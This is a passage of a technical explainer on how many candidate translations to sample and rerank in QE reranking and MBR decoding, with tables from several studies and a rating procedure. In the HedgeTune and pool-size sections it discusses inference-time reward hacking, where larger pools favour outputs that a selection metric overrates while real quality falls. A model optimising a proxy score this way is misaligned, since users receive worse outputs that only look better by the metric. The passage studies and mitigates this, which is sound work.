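A direct test would need many ratings because neighbouring pool sizes probably differ very little. If the difference between two outputs for the same segment has a standard deviation of 20 ESA points, an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two pool sizes requires about 125 segments. For a one-point difference, each pair of pool sizes requires about 3,100. Tan and colleagues planned to add ratings at other pool sizes to the final version of their paper, but with 50 segments per pool size, those ratings could reveal only a large peak.

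## Where returns flatten and when to stop sampling

Each doubling of the pool adds less than the one before. If metric scores are normally distributed, going from 8 to 16 candidates raises the expected top score by 0.34 standard deviations, and going from 512 to 1,024 raises it by 0.20. On a chart with pool size on the horizontal axis, this slow rise looks like a plateau. For a developer, returns have flattened when another doubling would improve translations too little to justify the extra computation. That point depends on the judge, translation model and sampling rule.

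### Why there is no single plateau

*Quality Estimation Reranking for Document-Level Translation* (Mrozinski, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tested pools of 1 to 32 translations of paragraphs and whole documents between English and Japanese. When CometKiwi selected from the output of ALMA-7B, a language model tuned for translation, the BLEURT score rose from 47.77 with one candidate to 52.48 with 32. Each doubling of the pool added less than the one before (1.65, 1.12, 0.79, 0.65 and 0.50 points), but the gains had not stopped at 32 candidates.

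The results were very different with EAPrompt, a selection metric in which a language model lists a translation's major and minor errors. The table shows how three judges scored its selections. GEMBA-DA is a language model that scores each translation from 0 to 100, and Yaraku Translate is a commercial system. Bold marks the highest score in each row.

| Translation model and judge | N = 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
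|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMA, GEMBA-DA | 47.39 | 49.18 | 50.40 | 51.15 | 51.42 | **51.53** |
| ALMA, BLEURT | 47.77 | 48.31 | 48.64 | **48.76** | 48.71 | 48.57 |
| ALMA, COMET-22 | 72.62 | **72.88** | 72.76 | 72.40 | 71.88 | 71.30 |
| NLLB, COMET-22 | 73.72 | 74.20 | **74.33** | 74.08 | 73.65 | 72.97 |
| Yaraku Translate, COMET-22 | 78.61 | 79.86 | 80.57 | 80.87 | **81.00** | 80.93 |

For the same ALMA translations, the best pool size is 2 according to COMET-22, 8 according to BLEURT and at least 32 according to GEMBA-DA. When COMET-22 is the only metric used for evaluation, the best size is 2, 4 or 16 depending on the translation model. The three models also generated candidates differently (nucleus sampling, epsilon sampling and a varied form of beam search), so the translation model may not explain the whole difference.

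Mrozinski and colleagues point out that the declines likely stem from how EAPrompt counts errors. It may record a nonsensical translation as one major error and an understandable but flawed one as several errors, so the nonsense scores better. A larger pool is more likely to contain such nonsense. Adding a "critical" error category with a much heavier penalty helped, but with ALMA the COMET-22 score still peaked in small pools.

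Selection also helped less with long documents. The best trained metric improved BLEURT by 5.09 points on average with 32 candidates, but by only 2.34 points on documents of 512 to 1,024 tokens. Many of the metrics accept only 512 tokens, which explains part of the difference. Averaging probably contributes too. If sentence quality varies independently, the average quality of a 16-sentence document varies a quarter as much as that of a single sentence, so choosing among whole documents gains a quarter as much.

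The sampling rule determines how much the candidates differ. Returns can flatten because the candidates are nearly identical, as in the Korean–Italian experiment at low temperatures, even if the model could produce much better translations with other sampling settings.

### Stopping when the best score settles

A developer can also let the pool size vary from sentence to sentence. Chen and colleagues designed a rule called QUIT for this:

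1. The system generates 8 candidates, adds them to the pool and records the best score in the pool.
2. It repeats this until it has recorded w scores, which form a window.
3. If the highest and lowest scores in the window differ by no more than 0.001, it stops and outputs the current winner.
4. Otherwise it starts a new window, up to a maximum of 512 candidates.

The table works through one decision for each selection method, with w = 4 and invented scores.

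| Candidates so far | QE reranking: best score after each batch | Range | MBR decoding: best score after each batch | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.781, 0.812, 0.812, 0.826 | 0.045 | 0.842, 0.829, 0.835, 0.833 | 0.013 |
| 64 | 0.834, 0.834, 0.834, 0.834 | 0 (stop) | 0.8341, 0.8326, 0.8332, 0.8337 | 0.0015 |
| 96 | – | – | 0.8335, 0.8338, 0.8333, 0.8336 | 0.0005 (stop) |

The stopping rule ends QE reranking at 64 candidates, even though the fifth batch had just raised the best score from 0.826 to 0.834. The rule misses this jump because it falls between two windows. In MBR decoding, the best score usually takes longer to settle because it moves up and down as new pseudo-references are added.

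Chen and colleagues tested QUIT on WMT24 and WMT25, which cover 19 language pairs, using Qwen3-8B and two specialized translation models, TranslateGemma and Hy-MT2. All candidates came from ancestral sampling at temperature 1.2. CometKiwi was the metric for QE reranking and COMET-22 for MBR decoding. With w = 8, QUIT made QE reranking 3.4 to 4.1 times as fast as using all 512 candidates, and MBR decoding 1.5 to 2.7 times as fast. Most automatic scores stayed within a small margin of the full-pool scores.

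### What a stable score means

In QE reranking, the point at which QUIT stops has very little to do with translation quality. Suppose that the candidates' scores are independent draws from the same distribution. The best candidate so far is then equally likely to be in any batch, so batch i sets a new best score with probability 1/i, whatever the metric measures. The probability that the best score stays constant throughout window number b is

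$$\frac{(b-1)w + 1}{b\,w}$$

With w = 8, the probability that a window is constant is 12.5% for the first window, 56% for the second and 71% for the third. By this calculation, a system that stops at the first constant window generates an average of 154 candidates. Chen and colleagues measured an average of 144 with a threshold close to zero, and 133 with the standard threshold of 0.001. With w = 16, the calculated average is 322 candidates, and 14% of sentences reach the maximum of 512. With the near-zero threshold, the measured average was 303, and 11% of sentences reached the maximum.

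The stopping rule saves computation because new best scores become rare in any sequence of random draws. It would therefore stop at almost the same pool sizes if random numbers replaced CometKiwi's scores, so it gives almost no information about whether the selected translation is good.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether the range of scores in a window identifies the sentences where stopping early makes a difference. On a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect, the range scored about 0.17 for QE reranking with the difference measured by xCOMET, and 0.16 with GEMBA. For MBR decoding, it scored 0.35 and 0.38.

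The MBR score is more informative, but it also stabilizes partly because each new batch of pseudo-references makes up a smaller share of the average. If a candidate's scores against individual pseudo-references have a standard deviation of 0.10, adding 8 pseudo-references to 64 typically moves the average by about 0.004, and adding 8 to 256 moves it by about 0.001. The threshold therefore matters much more in MBR decoding. When Chen and colleagues lowered it to 0.0001 with w = 8, 83% of sentences reached 512 candidates.

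### Quality along the QUIT curve

The average pool size varies with the window size, so the QUIT results also show roughly how scores change as the pool grows. The table gives the averages for QE reranking over the six combinations of model and test set. The average pool for the first row is about 25, estimated from the running times.

| Average pool size | CometKiwi (selection metric) | xCOMET | MetricX (lower is better) | GEMBA | ChrF++ |
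|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 25 | 0.7719 | 0.6634 | 5.85 | −7.37 | 40.61 |
| 59 | 0.7793 | 0.6683 | 5.72 | −7.23 | 40.49 |
| 133 | 0.7849 | 0.6723 | 5.62 | −7.16 | 40.29 |
| 281 | 0.7896 | 0.6748 | 5.54 | −7.15 | 40.08 |
| 512 | 0.7930 | 0.6758 | 5.50 | −7.22 | 39.69 |

CometKiwi showed little sign of a plateau. Its score rose by about 0.0048 per doubling between 59 and 133 candidates and still by about 0.0039 per doubling at the end. Over the same range, the gain in xCOMET fell from 0.0034 to 0.0012 per doubling. GEMBA barely changed between 133 and 281 candidates, and by 512 it had lost nearly all of its gain since 59. ChrF++ fell throughout, whereas in the study by Tan and colleagues it rose until 16 to 32 candidates.

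MBR decoding shows no such loss. As the average pool grew from 45 to 512 candidates, GEMBA improved from −7.28 to −6.98 and ChrF++ from 41.24 to 41.39. Most of the GEMBA improvement came by 252 candidates, when the score was −7.02.

The averages for QE reranking hide large differences between models. The next table gives the GEMBA scores for three window settings.

| Model and test set | w = 2 (about 25 candidates) | w = 8 (about 133 candidates) | All 512 candidates |
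|---|---|---|---|
| Hy-MT2, WMT24 | −1.98 | −2.06 | −2.37 |
| Hy-MT2, WMT25 | −4.77 | −4.74 | −4.88 |
| TranslateGemma, WMT24 | −3.01 | −3.01 | −3.12 |
| TranslateGemma, WMT25 | −7.12 | −6.86 | −6.80 |
| Qwen3, WMT24 | −8.37 | −7.92 | −7.91 |
| Qwen3, WMT25 | −18.97 | −18.37 | −18.24 |

For Hy-MT2 on WMT24, the shortest runs were the best. At 512 candidates, estimated errors were up by about a fifth and ChrF++ had fallen from 48.99 to 47.67. With MBR decoding, the same model's GEMBA score stayed between −1.77 and −1.82 at every setting, so a large pool did no visible harm. A larger pool helped Qwen3 on WMT25, where the GEMBA error estimates were highest.

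This fits Kovacs and colleagues' explanation of their own results, which was that selection has little to improve when a model already translates well, but can still introduce errors. But the three models also differ in many other ways, and six combinations are too few to show which difference is responsible.

Chen and colleagues built QUIT for speed and judged it by how closely its results matched the full pool's, so better translations can count as a failure. On WMT24 with Hy-MT2 and w = 4, QUIT failed the equivalence test on GEMBA although its score was better than the full pool's (−2.03 against −2.37).

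The curve is only approximate, because an average pool size of 133 combines sentences for which sampling stopped at 64 candidates with others for which it continued much longer. No human raters assessed the outputs. GEMBA is an automatic metric, and the language model it uses here, Gemma 4, comes from the same family as TranslateGemma. The decline with Hy-MT2 does not establish that quality fell, but it is a good reason to have people rate translations chosen from pools of different sizes.

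### Faster scoring with the same pool

Other methods speed up MBR decoding by making fewer metric comparisons. They still generate every candidate, so they do not reduce the chance that the pool contains one the metric overrates.

Faster MBR scoring methods also save little time when a large language model produces the candidates. In Chen and colleagues' tests, generating 512 candidates took 53.5 seconds per source segment and MBR scoring took 1.4 seconds. PruneMBR, which discards unpromising candidates after a few comparisons, cut the scoring time to 0.33 seconds, but the whole process was never more than 1.05 times as fast as without it.

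*Efficient Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding using Low-Rank Matrix Completion Algorithms* (Trabelsi, Vilar and colleagues, 2024) introduced PMBR, a method that reduces the number of metric evaluations. Scoring N candidates against N pseudo-references produces a table with N² entries. A candidate that scores well against one pseudo-reference tends to score well against the others, so PMBR can compute a random fraction of the entries and estimate the rest. It then selects the candidate with the best average score. With 128 candidates, computing one entry in 16 reduces metric evaluations from 16,384 to 1,024.

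Their pool-size curve for MBR decoding looks less favorable than Chen and colleagues' curve. They drew English–German candidates from PaLM 8B, a Google language model, using epsilon sampling with a threshold of 0.02, and selected with MetricX, here on a scale where higher is better. As the pool grew from 32 to 256 candidates, MetricX rose steadily from 76.4 to 77.2. COMET-22 rose from 83.5 to 83.6 at 64 candidates and then fell to 83.3. In German–English, COMET-22 was flat from 64 candidates on.

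A small human evaluation casts doubt on the decline. Professional translators used MQM to rate four versions of MBR decoding on 65 English–German examples for which all four had chosen different translations.

| Candidates and pseudo-references | Metric evaluations | COMET-22 | MQM error score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 and 256 | 65,536 | 83.33 | **1.169** |
| 256 and 256, with PMBR | 4,096 | 83.51 | 1.370 |
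| 64 and 64 | 4,096 | 83.59 | 1.566 |
| 256 and 16 | 4,096 | 83.11 | 1.746 |

COMET-22 scored the pool of 64 above the full pool of 256, but the raters preferred the pool of 256. This is one of the few human comparisons of two pool sizes, and it suggests that an independent metric can fall without the translations getting worse. Trabelsi and colleagues themselves put little weight on the ratings because there were so few.

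The researchers had suggested that PMBR might guard against overfitting to MetricX, because it lowered MetricX without lowering COMET-22. The ratings don't support this, since PMBR had a higher error score than full MBR decoding. The last row also gives a reason not to cut only the pseudo-references. With the same number of evaluations, 64 candidates and 64 pseudo-references did better than 256 candidates and 16 pseudo-references. The earlier experiments with BEER and BLEURT would suggest the opposite.

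### Tuning the pool size against a trusted judge

Economists have studied a similar stopping problem, called Pandora's box, in which a person pays to open boxes one at a time and keeps the best prize. The solution is to stop when the expected gain from another box is less than its cost. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) applies this rule to language models and reports the same average reward as best-of-N with 15% to 35% fewer outputs. That reward is the selection score, so the comparison has the same weakness as QUIT's.

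This weakness affects how long such a rule continues sampling. Suppose that scores are normally distributed and that another candidate is worth generating only if it is expected to raise quality by at least a hundredth of a standard deviation. If the rule counts each gain in score as an equal gain in quality, it stops at the first score more than 1.94 standard deviations above the mean, after 38 candidates on average. If only 40% of each gain in score is real, it should stop at the first score more than 1.57 standard deviations above the mean, after about 17. The developer cannot estimate this percentage from the metric alone and needs a more trustworthy judge.

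*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* proposes a method called HedgeTune that uses such a judge once, in advance. The developer scores a set of outputs with both the selection metric and the trusted judge, which could be an expensive model. HedgeTune converts each metric score to a percentile u and uses the judge's scores to estimate Q(u), the average quality at that percentile. As in the earlier formula for V(N), this determines the expected quality of the winner for every pool size. HedgeTune then looks for the N at which that quality stops rising:

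$$V'(N) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\,(1 + N \ln u)\,u^{N-1}\,du = 0$$

In the paper's simplest example, Q(u) is proportional to u¹²(1 − u). Quality is highest at about the 92nd percentile and falls to zero at the top. On a scale where the best possible output scores 1, a single sample has an expected quality of 0.19. Expected quality peaks at 0.68 with pools of 12 or 13 candidates, then falls to 0.37 with 64 and 0.03 with 1,024.

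The paper also claims to prove that, for any bounded quality measure, expected quality has at most one turning point as N grows. The claim is too strong. If Q(u) equals u² − 2u²⁰ + u²⁰⁰ plus a constant, expected quality peaks at 3 candidates, falls until about 117, and then rises. The claim holds if Q(u) changes direction at most once. A developer should therefore plot the whole curve instead of relying on the first N that solves the equation.

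Tests of the approach used 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each. Small reward models selected the responses, and a larger one provided the trusted score. Results depended heavily on the selection model. In some runs, the trusted score rose and then fell, especially if the selection model was trained on noisy labels or few examples. In others, it fell from the start, so the best pool size was 1. In a few, it stayed flat or fell at first and rose only in large pools.

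HedgeTune needs trusted scores for many outputs near the top of the metric's range, because those outputs determine what happens in large pools. An automatic judge can supply the scores cheaply, but the resulting N is only as reliable as the judge. If Trabelsi and colleagues had used COMET-22 as the trusted judge, 64 candidates would have looked better than 256, but the human ratings contradict that ranking.

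### A procedure for choosing the settings

Human raters can't assess every combination of pool size and sampling rule, so the following procedure for QE reranking uses automatic scores to find problems and reserves human ratings for the decisions that matter. The numbers are illustrative.

1. Set aside 700 source segments of the kind that the system will translate, and divide them into two halves. Decide in advance what difference in quality would justify the extra computation.
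2. Choose three sampling rules. Epsilon sampling with a threshold of 0.02 at temperature 1 is a reasonable first choice because it did best in the 2023 ratings. The others could be the same rule at temperature 0.7 and the system's current setting.
3. For the first half, generate 128 candidates per segment with each rule. Use the first 8 and the first 32 as the smaller pools. Also produce a greedy translation.
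4. Remove candidates in the wrong language before scoring. Check the selected outputs for missing text and wrong numbers, and compare them on metrics from several families. Discard a rule if it produces obvious failures, but do not choose the winner by its metric scores.
5. Have raters compare the three rules at 32 candidates with greedy search, using ESA. The same person should rate all the versions of a segment without knowing which is which.
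6. For the best rule, add ratings for 8 and 128 candidates. Choose the smallest pool that is good enough.
7. Compare the chosen setting with greedy search on the second half of the segments.

The last step is necessary because choosing the best of several settings is itself a form of best-of-N, so the winning setting's average rating tends to be too high.

| Comparison | Versions of each segment | Ratings |
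|---|---|---|
| Sampling rules at 32 candidates | 4, on 350 segments | 1,400 |
| Pools of 8 and 128 | 2, on the same 350 segments | About 525 |
| Final check against greedy search | 2, on 350 new segments | 700 |
| Total | | About 2,625 |

The second row needs 525 ratings instead of 700 because the pools overlap. The winner among 32 candidates is among the first 8 a quarter of the time, and the winner among 128 is among the first 32 just as often. In those cases, the winning translation already has a rating. At one minute per rating, the whole procedure would take about 44 hours of raters' time.

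If the standard deviation is 20 ESA points, as in the earlier estimates, 350 segments give an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference. Suppose the average ratings are 70.5 for greedy search, 71.0 for 8 candidates, 73.5 for 32 and 74.0 for 128. Each difference has a margin of error of about 2.1 points. The 2.5-point gain from 8 to 32 candidates is larger than that margin. The true effect of going from 32 to 128 could be anywhere from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 2.6. Unless a possible gain of 2.6 points would justify generating four times as many candidates, the developer should choose 32.

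The procedure could miss a rule that does best only in large pools, since it compares the rules at 32 candidates. Rating every rule at all three pool sizes would avoid this but raise the total to about 3,675.

A developer who can collect only 250 ratings should use them all to compare greedy search with one modest pool, which would detect a difference of about five points. A pool of 32 is a sensible choice because, in the normal model, it achieves 64% of the gain from 1,024 candidates with a much smaller risk of rare errors.

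A few hundred ratings can't rule out rare failures. If raters find no catastrophic error in 350 translations, the true rate could still be almost 0.9%. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% would take about 3,000 translations without a failure. Automatic checks for language, length and numbers can easily cover that many, and the developer should run them at the final pool size, since a smaller pool would contain fewer of the errors these checks detect.
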